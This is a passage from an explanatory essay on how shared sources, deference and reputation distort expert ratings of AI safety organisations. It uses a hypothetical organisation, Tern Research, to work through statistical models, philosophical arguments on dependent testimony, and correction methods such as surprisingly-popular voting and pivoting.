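group's correlation with the truth = one rater's correlation with the truth × √(n / (1 + (n − 1)r))

Here r is the correlation between the ratings themselves. Broomell and Budescu call this formula essentially equivalent to Clemen and Winkler's, but the two measure different things. In the example with accurate raters, averaging twenty scores cuts the error variance from 1 to 0.05. By Hogarth's measure, though, the nineteen extra raters add little, because a single rater's scores already have a correlation of 0.95 with true quality and averaging can only raise that to just under 1.

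### Twenty reasonable raters

Raters can share a large error even if each reasons well. Suppose twenty people rate Tern. Each has a private signal, such as their reading of a different Tern report, and all of them know Tern's public reputation. The private signals and the reputation are all right on average, and their errors are independent, each with variance 1.

A rater with two equally accurate pieces of evidence does best to average them, so each rater gives the midpoint between their private signal and Tern's reputation. The errors in the signal and the reputation each contribute 0.25 to the variance of the rating's error, for a total of 0.5, half the error variance of either piece of evidence alone.

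But the 0.25 from the reputation is the same error in all twenty ratings. It makes up half of each rating's error variance, so ρ = 0.25/0.5 = 0.5, and the effective number is:

20 / (1 + 19 × 0.5) = 1.9

The funder's average has an error variance of 0.2625. Averaging the private signals alone would have given a variance of 1/20 = 0.05. The typical error is therefore 0.51 points on the rating scale instead of 0.22. None of the twenty raters deferred to a leading figure, and all of them used their own evidence, unlike raters in an information cascade.

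If only four people had reported their private signals, the funder's error variance would have been 0.25, slightly lower than with all twenty reporting their best estimates. *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (2012) argues more generally that a panel of less expert but independent judges can outperform a smarter panel whose members depend on one another.

The outcome changes with the weight that raters give to the reputation:

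| Weight on reputation | Error variance of one rating | Correlation between errors | Effective number of 20 ratings | Error variance of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0 | 20 | 0.050 |
| 5% | 0.91 | 0.003 | 19.0 | 0.048 |
| 25% | 0.63 | 0.1 | 6.9 | 0.091 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 0.263 |
| 75% | 0.63 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.566 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1 | 1 | 1.000 |

A rater who wants their own rating to be accurate should give reputation 50% of the weight. A funder who will average everyone's ratings would prefer that each rater give it about 5%, because reputation is then one of 21 pieces of evidence and counts about as much as any other. This arithmetic underlies Emrik's suggestion that experts whom others rely on should be slower than decision-makers to adopt other people's views.

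In the 5% row, the effective number is slightly lower than in the row above, yet the average is slightly more accurate, because the reputation contains some information. The effective number measures only how much the ratings repeat one another, not how accurate each one is. If Tern's reputation had an error variance of only 0.01, sensible raters would rely on it almost completely. Their twenty ratings would count as about one, but its error variance would be about 0.01, much lower than the 0.05 from twenty private signals.

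Reputations in AI safety are unlikely to be that accurate, because nobody can check them against how much a project reduced the risk. The equal accuracy in the main example is also only an assumption. *Combining Overlapping Information* analyzes how a decision-maker should combine opinions with this kind of dependence, where experts share some of their information.

### Influence weights in a network

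The same calculation works if the funder thinks of the ratings as a network. Each rating is half reputation and half private signal, so the average of all twenty puts a weight of 0.5 on the reputation and 0.025 on each private signal. These are influence weights, the shares that each original source has in the final opinion. When sources have independent errors with a variance of 1, the error variance of the result is the sum of the squared weights:

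0.5² + 20 × 0.025² = 0.25 + 0.0125 = 0.2625

Nearly all of the error comes from the one source that has half the influence. With 1,000 raters instead of 20, the total variance would still be just over 0.25, even though the private signals would add almost nothing to it.

Influence can also build up as people talk. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) describes a model by Morris DeGroot in which people in a network repeatedly replace their opinions with weighted averages of their own and their contacts' opinions. Under mild conditions, they all converge on the same weighted average of their initial opinions.

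Suppose twenty raters and a leading researcher repeatedly revise their opinions. Each time, every rater gives equal weight to their own opinion and the researcher's, while the researcher gives 90% to their own and 10% to the raters' average. Their opinions converge on a weighted average in which the researcher's first opinion counts for five-sixths and the raters' first opinions share the other sixth. Adding more raters only divides that sixth among more people. If the researcher ignored the raters, as in the one-way deference that Emrik described, everyone would end up with the researcher's first opinion.

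Golub and Jackson (2010) studied when a growing network in this model gets close to the truth. *Granular DeGroot Dynamics* (2021) calls their condition "vanishing influence", which means that the largest influence weight shrinks towards zero as the network grows. Without it, according to *Learning from Neighbors about a Changing State* (2018), the network does not reach a precise estimate. The influence of the reputation in the twenty-rater example does not shrink this way, and neither does that of the researcher in the last example.

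The condition concerns very large networks, whereas AI safety has one or two thousand people and far fewer grantmakers. *Learning from Neighbors about a Changing State* cites earlier work showing that in a finite group, this kind of averaging can be far from the best use of the evidence. So a small field could lose much of what its members know even if none of them is especially prominent.

### Why experts' opinions overlap

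Broomell and Budescu collected correlations between experts' opinions from earlier studies. In one, thirteen managers and sales staff at Time magazine forecast its advertising from the same five pieces of information, and their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. Other studies reported correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. These are correlations between experts' opinions rather than between their errors, so part of each may come from experts being right.

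To explain why experts' opinions overlap, Broomell and Budescu modeled each opinion as a weighted average of cues plus random noise. A cue is any piece of information the expert uses, such as a medical test result or, for an AI safety project, its founder's CV. Two experts can agree because they weigh the cues similarly, because the cues are correlated, or because they share many cues. Over most of the range Broomell and Budescu considered realistic, the correlation between cues affected agreement more than how similarly the experts weighed them.

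Correlations between cues make it harder for a funder to get independent ratings by choosing raters with different priorities. Suppose one rater judges organisations only by where the founder used to work, and another only by how famous the advisers are. They use different evidence, but if the two cues have a correlation of 0.8 and neither rater makes random errors, their ratings will also have a correlation of 0.8.

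Broomell and Budescu tested the model on 16 self-described baseball experts, who estimated players' value from four or five statistics without seeing their names. Different groups saw different statistics. In the group whose statistics were most closely correlated (0.74 on average), the experts' estimates had an average correlation of 0.88. In the group whose statistics were least correlated (0.27), the estimates had an average correlation of 0.61. The model's predictions for the four groups were off by 0.02 to 0.08. However, the researchers had worked out each expert's weights and noise from the same estimates whose correlation they then predicted, which makes the close fit weaker evidence for the model.

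The experts' accuracy can't explain all of this agreement. Their estimates had an average correlation of 0.66 with the players' real value. If their errors had been independent, the estimates of two typical experts would have had a correlation of about 0.66², or 0.44, which is lower than the correlation in any of the four groups. So these experts made some of the same mistakes. The experiment encouraged this by giving everyone in a group only the same few statistics. AI safety raters can look for their own evidence, but they may not if a project's reputation is easier to find.

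The model can also help a funder decide whether to recruit another rater or give the existing ones more information. Broomell and Budescu found that, all else equal, adding a judge usually helps more than adding a cue (a piece of information the judges use). An extra cue that closely resembles the others can do slight harm because it makes the judges more alike. If the new cue is different enough, the advantage of an extra judge can disappear, and in the baseball data an extra cue helped slightly more than an extra expert.

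### Majority votes with an opinion leader

Many funding decisions are closer to a vote than to an average. According to the Condorcet jury theorem, if voters are independent and each is right more than half the time, the majority will almost certainly be right when the group is large enough.

Boland, Proschan and Tong (1989), in *Modelling dependence in simple and indirect majority systems*, studied voters who depend on one another. Karge, Burkhardt and colleagues (2024), in *To Lead or to be Led*, describe their model of an opinion leader who announces a view but doesn't vote. Each voter adopts the leader's view with probability π and otherwise follows their own signal. The leader is as accurate as each voter.

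Suppose the leader's signal and each voter's own signal are right 70% of the time, and each voter follows the leader with probability π. When the leader is wrong, a voter is right only if they ignore the leader and their own signal is correct, which has probability (1 − π) × 0.7. A large group will overrule the leader only if this probability is more than half, so π must be below about 29%.

| Chance that a voter follows the leader | Majority of 101 is wrong | Majority of 1,001 is wrong |
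|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.001% | practically never |
| 10% | 0.1% | practically never |
| 20% | 3% | 0.002% |
| 30% | 17% | 22% |
| 40% | 28% | 30% |
| 50% | 30% | 30% |

Adding voters makes the group more reliable below the threshold but less reliable just above it, because there the majority of a larger group is more likely to repeat what the leader said. At 50%, a thousand voters are no more reliable than the leader alone.

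The effective number can greatly overstate the reliability of a majority vote when the voters' shared mistakes come from one person, because the formula describes the error variance of an average. When each voter follows the leader 30% of the time, the errors of any two voters have a correlation of only 0.09, so by the formula 101 votes are worth about 10 independent ones. A majority of 11 independent voters would be wrong about 8% of the time, but a majority of the 101 is wrong 17% of the time.

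Karge and colleagues show that below the threshold, a large enough group reaches the right answer however bad the leader is. Above it, a group with a very good leader can still do better than a few independent voters. If half of the voters followed someone who was right 95% of the time, a large group's majority vote would be wrong 5% of the time. That is far worse than 101 independent voters would do, but better than five, who would be wrong 16% of the time. So a funder with only a few raters may do well to accept some deference to one of them, if it has good reason to think that person is excellent.

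Karge and colleagues also cite an argument that a group does better with several opinion leaders than with one. That advantage depends on the leaders making different mistakes, so it disappears if their views are perfectly correlated.

### A guru and his followers

Philosophers have debated the same problem without assuming that anyone averages scores or counts votes. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked when a novice who can't judge the evidence should side with the larger group of experts. He imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. The followers are as reliable as the guru, but once the novice has heard the guru's opinion, hearing theirs gives the novice no further evidence.

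Goldman showed this with probabilities. Suppose a leading researcher says that Tern is good, and then a second person agrees. A novice who thought that Tern was equally likely to be good or bad should now believe:

odds that Tern is good = (chance the leader says "good" if Tern is good / chance if it is bad) × (chance the second person then agrees if Tern is good / chance if it is bad)

A blind follower always agrees, whether Tern is good or bad, so the last fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. The fraction is also 1 if the follower agrees only 80% or 40% of the time, as long as the chance is the same in both cases. Goldman called such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". The table uses a leader who calls 70% of good projects good and 30% of bad ones.

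| What the second person does | Agrees if Tern is good | Agrees if Tern is bad | Probability that Tern is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always repeats the leader | 100% | 100% | 70% |
| Usually repeats the leader without checking | 80% | 80% | 70% |
| Checks the leader's reasons and catches some mistakes | 90% | 60% | 78% |
| Judges Tern independently | 70% | 30% | 84% |

The third row matters because it allows for people who start from a leader's opinion. Goldman wrote that someone who hears another expert's reasons adds evidence if they look for objections the expert missed and find that those objections fail. Their agreement is evidence if they would have disagreed had the leader been wrong. A funder can therefore learn something from a rater who first heard about Tern from a famous admirer, if the rater then tested the admirer's reasons.

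On this account, a small minority can outweigh a large majority. Suppose the leader and fifty blind followers say that Tern is good, while two independent raters, each right 70% of the time, say that it is bad. The vote is 51 to 2, but the fifty followers add no evidence, so the probability that Tern is good is 30%.

The novice still has to work out who is independent. John Pollock suggested to Goldman that people should assume independence unless they have evidence against it. Goldman disagreed, because experts in one field are very often influenced by the same third person even if they haven't influenced each other. His caution seems the better starting point in a field as small as AI safety. Goldman's argument relies on the principle that opinions which depend on one another add nothing. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, argues that this principle isn't true in general and that its formal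 proof makes an illegitimate assumption.

### Lackey's reply

Lackey argued in 2013 that an opinion can depend entirely on someone else's and still add support. In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett explains Lackey's argument using a student who copies a classmate's answer in a logic exam. The student may have done some checking before copying the answer, and a checked answer is more likely to be right. Even if the student checked only that the classmate was good at logic, the copying is evidence that the classmate is reliable.

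An invented example shows how much that evidence might be worth. A funder thinks a researcher who praised Tern is equally likely to be an expert, whose verdicts are right 90% of the time, or to be guessing. The praise makes it 70% likely that Tern is good. If a colleague's endorsement of the researcher raises the chance of expertise to 80%, the chance that Tern is good rises to 82%. But even if endorsements from a hundred more colleagues removed all doubt about the researcher's expertise, that chance could not exceed 90%, because their endorsements can't correct an expert's mistakes about Tern.

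Lackey agreed that a student who copied blindly would add nothing, but gave a different reason. In her view, someone who would copy any answer, however absurd, is being irrational, and their opinion deserves no weight for that reason alone. She therefore saw no need for a general rule against counting dependent opinions.

Barnett answered with a case in which everyone is rational. Millions of people use one method to tell whether a chick is male or female, and a woman called Dawn uses another. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies them. Dawn says a particular chick is female, and the millions say it is male. Exactly one method has failed and the two are equally reliable, so an onlooker should think the two answers about equally likely. The millions of opinions count as one because anyone who knew one of them could have predicted the rest.

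Barnett's case is closer to AI safety than the guru case is. Raters of AI safety work may be careful and never copy a score, but if they all judge a project by the same test, such as whether a leading conference accepted its paper, they will share that test's errors.

Goldman and Lackey disagree less than they seem to. A student who checks the answer would sometimes reject a wrong one, which is the partial independence Goldman required. On either account, a funder needs to know whether this rater would have said something different if the leading figure had been wrong about the project.

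### Whether readers notice

People who read ratings often treat those with shared sources as if they were independent, which Enke and Zimmermann (2019) call correlation neglect. This can create a false impression of wide agreement, which Yousif and colleagues (2019) call an illusion of consensus. Broomell and Budescu cite studies in which people were highly confident in opinions that many others shared.

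Richardson, Davis and Keil's *Agenda setting and The Emperor's New Clothes* reviews experiments that used urns of coloured balls. In one by Xie and Hayes, participants watched several people each draw a ball and say which colour they thought was more common in the urn. Some heard the earlier answers before giving their own, while others answered privately. When everyone gave the same answer, participants trusted it equally in both cases. When participants saw the two versions side by side, about 35 to 40% defended each as more informative, and a quarter thought they were equally good.

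In an earlier experiment by Whalen and others, participants became more sceptical if one of three people disagreed, or if all three had looked at the same ball instead of each drawing their own. They noticed an obviously shared source, but were much less likely to notice that people with separate evidence might have influenced one another.

Richardson and colleagues don't think this proves that people fail to notice when answers depend on one another. Participants had little reason to expect that someone who had drawn a red ball would ignore it and repeat a stranger's "blue". This fits the earlier finding that people in cascade experiments copy others less than they should. If speakers mostly follow their own evidence, their public answers are almost as informative as private ones, so participants were not far wrong to treat the two alike.

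People seem to be more careful when they know about the speakers' relationships. Richardson and colleagues describe work by Mercier and Miton, who found that people discount a witness who supports a friend's alibi but not one who contradicts it. Richardson's group also ran three experiments in which an invented engineering team chose between two model aeroplanes by voting aloud in turn. They varied whether one member was described as very popular and whether that person spoke first or last. They report that participants expected speaking order and status to create a gap between what members said and what they believed. Participants' trust in the team's consensus depended on how well they thought it reflected the members' real beliefs.

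A funder reading ten endorsements of Tern usually knows less than those participants did. The funder can see that one of the names is famous, but a list of endorsements seldom records who spoke first, who had read whose opinion, or who hopes to work for whom. Even a funder who wants to discount repeated opinions may therefore be unable to identify them.

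## Detecting and correcting shared error in a set of ratings

If fifteen people all give a hypothetical organization called Tern Research an 8, Tern may be good, the raters may share a mistaken assumption, or most of them may have copied one admirer. A funder can't tell which from the scores alone and needs other information, such as a separate measure of the work, the dates of the ratings, or a record of what each rater had read and whom they relied on.

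Nobody appears to have published tests of this kind on ratings of AI safety organisations. Evidence of the tests' weaknesses comes from statistics and peer review. Researchers have tried the methods for correcting shared error mostly on quizzes, prices and biased coins, though one survey of AI safety researchers collected the sort of data these methods require.

### Whether fame predicts ratings of equally good work

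The most obvious test is to compare organisations whose work is equally good and see whether those with famous founders get higher ratings. The funder needs a measure of fame taken before the ratings, such as how many people in the field recognise the founder's name. It also needs a measure of the work's quality that doesn't depend on the same raters, such as scores from outsiders who read the reports with the names removed.

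A poor measure of the work can make fair raters look biased. Suppose that organisations with famous founders deserve 1 point more on average, and that every rater scores every organisation correctly. But among equally famous organisations, half the variation in the funder's measure of quality is error. A standard regression that estimates the effect of fame while holding this measure fixed will give the measure only half weight. It will therefore attribute half a point of the gap to quality and, wrongly, the other half-point to fame.

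*On Testing for Biases in Peer Review* (Stelmakh, Shah and Singh, 2019) identified a problem in the analysis of the web-search conference where some reviewers could see authors' names. The analysis measured a paper's quality by the scores of reviewers who couldn't see names, but the correlation between two such reviewers' scores for the same paper was only 0.37. In simulations with no bias and better agreement than that, a test designed to give false alarms at most 5% of the time could give them 50% of the time or more. Larger samples made the problem worse, because they made the false result more statistically significant. Stelmakh and colleagues did not claim that the conference's reviewers were unbiased. They proposed comparing the two groups of reviews directly, which avoids estimating a paper's true quality.

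The funder can also make the opposite mistake. Fame attracts citations too, so if the funder measures quality by citations and holds them fixed, this removes part of fame's effect on the ratings, which is what the funder is trying to find.

### Whether ratings moved after a prominent person spoke

A funder with dated ratings can check whether an organisation's ratings rose after a leading researcher praised it. The funder also needs ratings of organisations the researcher didn't mention, in case all scores were rising. If the average for Tern, the praised organisation, rises from 5.5 to 6.5 while the average for the others rises from 5.4 to 5.8, the change left to explain is 0.6 points rather than 1.

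The researcher may have spoken because Tern had just published something impressive, in which case raters could have changed their scores after reading it themselves. They could also have found the researcher's reasons convincing, which isn't deference. A change in scores is stronger evidence of deference when the researcher gave only a verdict, with no new evidence or argument. Even then, unchanged scores don't show that raters were independent, because they may have already heard the researcher's opinion in private.

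### Whether raters who read the work differ from those who did not

To compare the scores of readers and non-readers, the funder needs each rater to record what they had read before scoring. If people who hadn't read Tern's reports rated it much higher than people who had, its reputation may be better than its work. If many organisations are rated, the funder can check whether fame predicts non-readers' scores more strongly than readers' scores.

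But people choose what to read, and those who open Tern's reports may already have admired it, which would raise the readers' average and hide a reputation effect among the non-readers. A stronger link with fame among non-readers doesn't prove that they were careless, because relying on the founder's record can be sensible. Reading doesn't rule out deference either, since Chloe had read Tern's report before she wrote her 8.

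### Whether raters who name the same sources agree more

In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Clarke (2022) suspected that everything the community knew about timelines might come from the same ten or so people. A funder could look for this pattern in ratings by asking each rater whose opinions had influenced them, then checking whether pairs of raters who name the same person agree more than other pairs do.

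Extra agreement could have an innocent cause, since two people who value careful theory may follow the same theorist and independently like the same organisations. Unusually close agreement would be more suspicious if it appeared only for organisations that the theorist had publicly judged. The test also depends on raters knowing and admitting where their views came from, which respondents to the timelines survey found hard. It fails when shared error is at its worst, because if all fifteen raters rely on one person, there is no independent group to compare them with.

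### Fifteen raters and twenty organisations

All four tests need more data than AI safety funders are likely to have. A panel of 15 is realistic, since CaML's *Community polls on alignment controversies II* had one of that size. Suppose 15 raters each score the same 20 organisations from 0 to 10, and ten of these have famous founders. After adjusting for a perfectly fair measure of the work, those ten average 6.4 and the other ten average 5.9.

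The half-point gap may not be a fame bonus. Suppose the organisations also differ by about 1 point for reasons that all the raters notice but the measure misses, and that each rater's own error on a single score is typically 1.5 points. The 95% confidence interval for the bonus then runs from about −0.5 to +1.5, so the data are compatible with a small penalty, no bonus or a very large bonus.

The next table gives each test's approximate chance of detecting a real effect of half a point at the 5% significance level. Half a point is more than twice the 0.19-point gap that visible names might explain between the lowest and highest tiers of institutions at ICLR. The last column gives the effect size that each test would detect 80% of the time.

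| Test | Comparison | Chance of detecting a half-point effect | Effect detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fame | 10 famous founders, 10 others | 17% | 1.4 points |
| Prominent speaker | 3 organisations praised, 17 not mentioned | 22% | 1.2 points |
| Reading | 7 raters who read the work, 8 who did not | 19% | 1.3 points |
| Shared source | 5 raters who name one person, 10 others | 24% | 0.9 points |

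The second row assumes that news typically shifts an organisation's average by half a point between the two rounds, and that individual raters' scores change by about 1.5 points for their own reasons. The third row assumes that raters differ by about half a point in how much they favour famous founders. In the last row, the effect is the typical size of the error the five raters share.

A funder who runs the fame test and finds no significant gap has learned very little. If a half-point bonus and no bonus seemed equally likely beforehand, a negative result lowers the probability of the bonus only from 50% to about 47%. A positive result would raise that probability to about 77%, but it would exaggerate the size of the bonus. The gap has to be at least about 1 point to be significant here, which is twice the true half-point effect.

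The funder's 300 ratings cover only 20 organisations, and all 15 scores for one organisation share whatever the measure missed about it. Treating the 300 scores as independent would produce false alarms about 40% of the time instead of 5%. Recruiting more raters wouldn't help much. To detect a half-point bonus 80% of the time, the funder would need about 145 organisations, but the 2025 count included only 67 active ones doing technical safety work. Funders could pool scores for separate reports or from several years, though scores for the same organisation still wouldn't be fully independent.

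### Surprisingly popular answers

Another approach tries to correct shared error without first proving it exists. Each rater gives their own opinion and predicts what the other raters will say. Raters can usually predict the part of the group's opinion that rests on common knowledge, such as a founder's fame. Any difference between the actual opinions and the predictions may come from what raters learned on their own.

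*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) turned this idea into a rule for choosing between two answers. The rule selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted. In one of the paper's studies, people were asked whether Philadelphia was the capital of Pennsylvania. Most wrongly said yes, probably because they knew it as a large, historic city in the state. A minority said no, presumably because they knew that the capital was Harrisburg. People who said yes expected nearly everyone to agree, while people who said no expected to be outnumbered. The average prediction for "yes" was therefore higher than its actual share, which made "no" surprisingly popular.

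Suppose 20 raters vote on whether Tern's testing method is sound. They know that if it is sound, each has a 90% chance of judging it so. If it is flawed, 60% will still call it sound, because the founder's reputation reassures them and the flaw is hard to spot. Before the vote, the method seems equally likely to be sound or flawed, and the majority will probably say "sound" either way.

If a method is equally likely to be sound or flawed, and 90% of raters would call a sound method sound but 60% would also call a flawed one sound, then a rater who judges the method sound puts the probability of that at 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6) = 60%. That rater expects 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60% = 78% of the others to say "sound". A rater who has noticed a flaw puts the probability that the method is sound at 20% and expects 66% of the others to say "sound". If 12 of 20 raters say "sound", the average prediction is about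 73% but the actual share is 60%. "Flawed" is the surprisingly popular answer because more raters chose it than predicted, even though it lost the vote.

With these numbers, the rule effectively raises the share of votes needed for "sound" from 50% to 75%. If the method is flawed, 20 raters using the rule will reach the wrong answer about 9% of the time, compared with 81% for a majority vote. This improvement depends on the raters knowing how often people miss such flaws.

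Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21% fewer errors than majority voting. It cut errors by 48% on state capitals but only 14% on general knowledge. On the general knowledge questions, people mostly predicted that answers would split almost evenly, so the rule had little chance to overturn the majority.

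The artworks are the closest comparison to AI safety projects, because art professionals had to judge the value of unfamiliar work. Each of them allowed for the rarity of expensive pieces, so a vote counted the same knowledge many times. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of placing it above $30,000, but a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. The rule reduced the share of votes needed for a high price from half to about a quarter. In AI safety, it might similarly help identify an unusually good project when the panel's members all know that most projects achieve little.

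Art has a market price, and the other questions also had known answers. Prelec and colleagues point out that the rule can also be used on unverifiable claims, but then nobody can check whether it worked. An improvement is also hard to demonstrate with few questions. In their simulations, the rule's advantage over majority voting was statistically significant in only 40% of studies with 50 questions and 30 respondents.

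### Pivoting away from shared information

Funders often want an average score instead of a yes or no. Palley and Soll (2019), in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, asked people for their own estimate and for their guess at the average estimate of everyone else. Their method, pivoting, moves the group's average away from the average guess. The simplest version is:

corrected rating = 2 × mean rating − mean prediction

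In the example with twenty reasonable raters, each rating was half Tern's reputation and half the rater's private signal, and the average had an error variance of 0.2625. Suppose each rater also predicts the average of the other nineteen ratings. They know those ratings will be half reputation. They can't see the others' private signals, so their best guess at these is their own estimate of Tern's quality, which is their rating. The prediction is therefore half reputation and half their own rating, or three-quarters reputation and one-quarter private signal.

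Suppose Tern deserves a 5, its reputation suggests an 8 and the private signals average 5. The mean rating is 6.5 and the mean prediction is 7.25. The corrected rating is 2 × 6.5 − 7.25 = 5.75, which removes half of the error. *Neutral Pivoting* (Rilling, 2024) proposes a correction twice as large, 3 × mean rating − 2 × mean prediction, which here gives 5.

| How the funder combines the answers | Weight on reputation | Weight on the mean private signal | Error variance |
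|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rating | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.263 |
| 2 × mean rating − mean prediction | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0.091 |
| 3 × mean rating − 2 × mean prediction | 0 | 1 | 0.050 |
| Best possible use of all the evidence | 1/21 | 20/21 | 0.048 |

Palley and Soll's version reduces the typical error from 0.51 points to 0.30. The funder doesn't need to know how much weight the raters gave to reputation, because some of it can be inferred from their predictions. Rilling shows that in a large group, under the model's assumptions, his version makes the largest correction of this type whose expected squared error never exceeds the plain average's. His version may not help in a small group. With three raters in the Tern example, it is no better than the plain average, while Palley and Soll's still reduces the error variance from 0.33 to 0.25.

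Rilling compared these methods on twelve sets of real judgments, including calories in pictured meals, grocery prices and basketball results. Both versions had smaller errors than the plain average in all twelve. For Palley and Soll's version, the improvement was 5% for calories and ranged from less than 1% for one round of basketball games to 29% for a coin experiment in which each person had separate private evidence.

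*Boosting the Wisdom of Crowds Within a Single Judgment Problem* (Palley and Satopää, 2023) describes a more elaborate method, which uses the predictions to give each rater a different weight. It beat Palley and Soll's version in eleven of the twelve sets. None of the twelve involved ratings of research or organisations.

### Correcting accept and reject votes for reputation

*Calibrating "Cheap Signals" in Peer Review without a Prior* (Lu and Kong, 2023) proposes a score for panels with as few as three reviewers who vote to accept or reject. The score is meant to remove the influence of things like authors' reputations. It takes the share of "accept" votes and subtracts the share that reviewers would have expected in advance, which is inferred from their predictions. It then divides the result by a measure of how strongly their votes are related, to allow for some papers getting less careful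 reviews than others.

Suppose two of three reviewers vote to accept a famous team's paper. Those two predicted that 80% of reviewers would accept it, and the third predicted 60%. These predictions imply an expected share of 75%, so the paper did worse than expected, and its score is −0.43. An unknown team's paper gets only one "accept" vote out of three, but the reviewer who accepted it predicted that 40% would do so, and the other two predicted 10%. The expected share is 14%, so the paper's score is +0.99, higher than the famous team's paper despite fewer "accept" votes.

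This is the right ranking only if the difference in expectations is due to bias. Lu and Kong's model assumes that, before anyone reviews them, the two papers are equally likely to be good. If the famous team usually does better work, the score subtracts an advantage the team has earned. A funder who uses the score to rate AI safety projects is therefore choosing not to count a founder's record.

### When raters' predictions mislead

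All these corrections depend on people predicting others' opinions well, and for the right reasons. The best direct evidence from AI safety is a 2024 survey of about 125 alignment researchers, described in AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*. Respondents rated how promising they found various research directions and predicted the community's views. Their predictions were accurate, so pivoting would have made little difference to the ratings.

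This result may be falsely reassuring, because complete deference would also produce it. If everyone repeats Tern's reputation, all the ratings and predictions are 8, and the corrected rating is 2 × 8 − 8 = 8. Pivoting can only amplify private evidence that has already influenced the ratings, so it can't recover Chloe's original 4 if she writes 8 and predicts 8.

On other questions, the researchers misjudged one another's views. They generally didn't expect AI to match people in all areas within five years, but thought that the community did. Pivoting would have moved the group's answer even further from this supposed consensus. We don't yet know whether that would have made the answer more accurate.

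Such a gap may also arise because raters are predicting the views of a different group from the one surveyed. In a parallel survey, effective altruists rated AI risk as less promising than they expected their community to. A commenter on *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* replied that, in much larger samples, highly engaged members favoured causes concerned with the long-term future, while less engaged members favoured more immediate ones. If respondents were predicting the views of the engaged members they usually met, but the survey reached a different mix, pivoting would have mistaken that difference for private knowledge. A funder should therefore ask raters to predict the average rating of a specific panel rather than the opinion of "the community".

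Many people also assume that others think as they do. If every rater predicts their own rating, the mean prediction equals the mean rating and pivoting corrects nothing. If their predictions fall halfway between their own rating and the rational prediction, the error variance in the Tern example is 0.16 instead of 0.09. This may partly explain why the best multiple of the gap between ratings and predictions was more than five in half of Rilling's data sets, although it could also mean that people had little private information. For the same reason, pivoting won't remove a halo effect that raters don't notice in themselves or expect in others.

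Predictions may also be noisy. CaML found that people had very different intuitions about where the alignment community stood on disputed questions. If each prediction in the Tern example has a random error of about 1 point, the error variance after Palley and Soll's correction rises from 0.09 to 0.14, still clearly better than the uncorrected 0.26. Rilling's larger correction magnifies the noise, so its error variance rises from 0.05 to 0.25, almost no better than without correction.

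Pivoting works less well when raters' private evidence comes from the same source. If ten raters have all read the same misleading report on Tern, their shared mistake looks like inside knowledge, and the correction gives it more weight. In a coin experiment where the better-informed people had all seen the same extra flips, Palley and Soll's version reduced the error by only 8%, which was not statistically significant.

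Palley and Soll also report that the correction helped most with nearly fair coins and less with strongly biased ones, probably because some people already believed that coins are fair. If AI safety raters expect every project to be about average, the correction might likewise help less with exceptionally good or bad projects, which are the ones a funder most wants to identify.

Finally, raters can manipulate the result. Someone who wants Tern to be funded can predict that the others will dislike it. In a panel of twenty, a rater who lowers their prediction by 4 points raises the corrected rating by 0.2, as much as they would raise a plain average by adding 4 points to their own rating. Prelec and colleagues recommend a payment scheme called the Bayesian truth serum, which rewards accurate predictions and answers that are more common than predicted. Under its assumptions, people do best by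 answering honestly, but a small payment may not matter much to a rater who hopes to work for Tern's founder.

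## Collecting ratings that depend less on reputation

Finding errors that raters share once the ratings are in takes more data than most AI safety funders have, so a donor may do better to collect the ratings differently. Nobody appears to have tested the safeguards below on ratings of AI safety work. The evidence for them comes mostly from medical grants and scientific journals.

In *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, Boudreau (2026) reviewed 52 published experiments on working peer-review systems. He concluded that new procedures often change how reviewers behave but have little effect on their judgments, which depend mainly on who the reviewers are and what they know. The experiments had no measure of the work's true quality, so they can't show which procedures made judgments more accurate. Still, his conclusion suggests that a donor should put more effort into choosing raters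 than into designing the rating form.

### Choosing raters from several circles

Raters who trained or work together tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose the donor wants ten raters, and errors have a correlation of 0.5 between raters from the same circle and 0.1 between raters from different circles.

| Panel | Effective number of ratings |
|---|---|
| Ten raters from one circle | 1.8 |
| Five from each of two circles | 2.9 |
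| Two from each of five circles | 4.3 |

However, people from distant circles may know less about the work. Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, measured this trade-off at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where committees of scientists score applications for medical research grants. Li counted a reviewer as related to an applicant if the reviewer had recently cited the applicant's work.

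Good scientists get more citations, so reviewers who have cited an applicant might support them simply because the applicant is good. *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2013), an earlier draft of the study, explains how it dealt with this. Using almost 100,000 applications, it compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of committee members but by different numbers of permanent members. Permanent members had similar qualifications to temporary ones but more influence, so an applicant cited by three permanent members and one temporary member had more powerful readers than an applicant cited by one permanent member and three temporary ones.

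Li also needed a measure of quality for rejected applications. NIH applicants often propose work they have nearly finished, so many publish it even without the grant. Li matched applications to papers published soon afterwards and counted the papers' citations.

Reviewers who worked in an applicant's area favoured that applicant. Teplitskiy, Acuna and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review*, quote Li's published estimate that each additional permanent review panel member who had cited an applicant raised the chance of funding by 2.2%. But these reviewers were also better at telling strong applications from weak ones. According to the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), Li estimated that excluding them would have lowered the average quality of funded projects by about 3%.

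This result only narrowly favors expertise, and it relies on citations to measure quality. A reviewer who knows a subfield well may be good at predicting what its members will cite but not what will help patients. The difference could be larger for AI safety, because a subfield can go on citing its own work whether or not that work reduces the risk.

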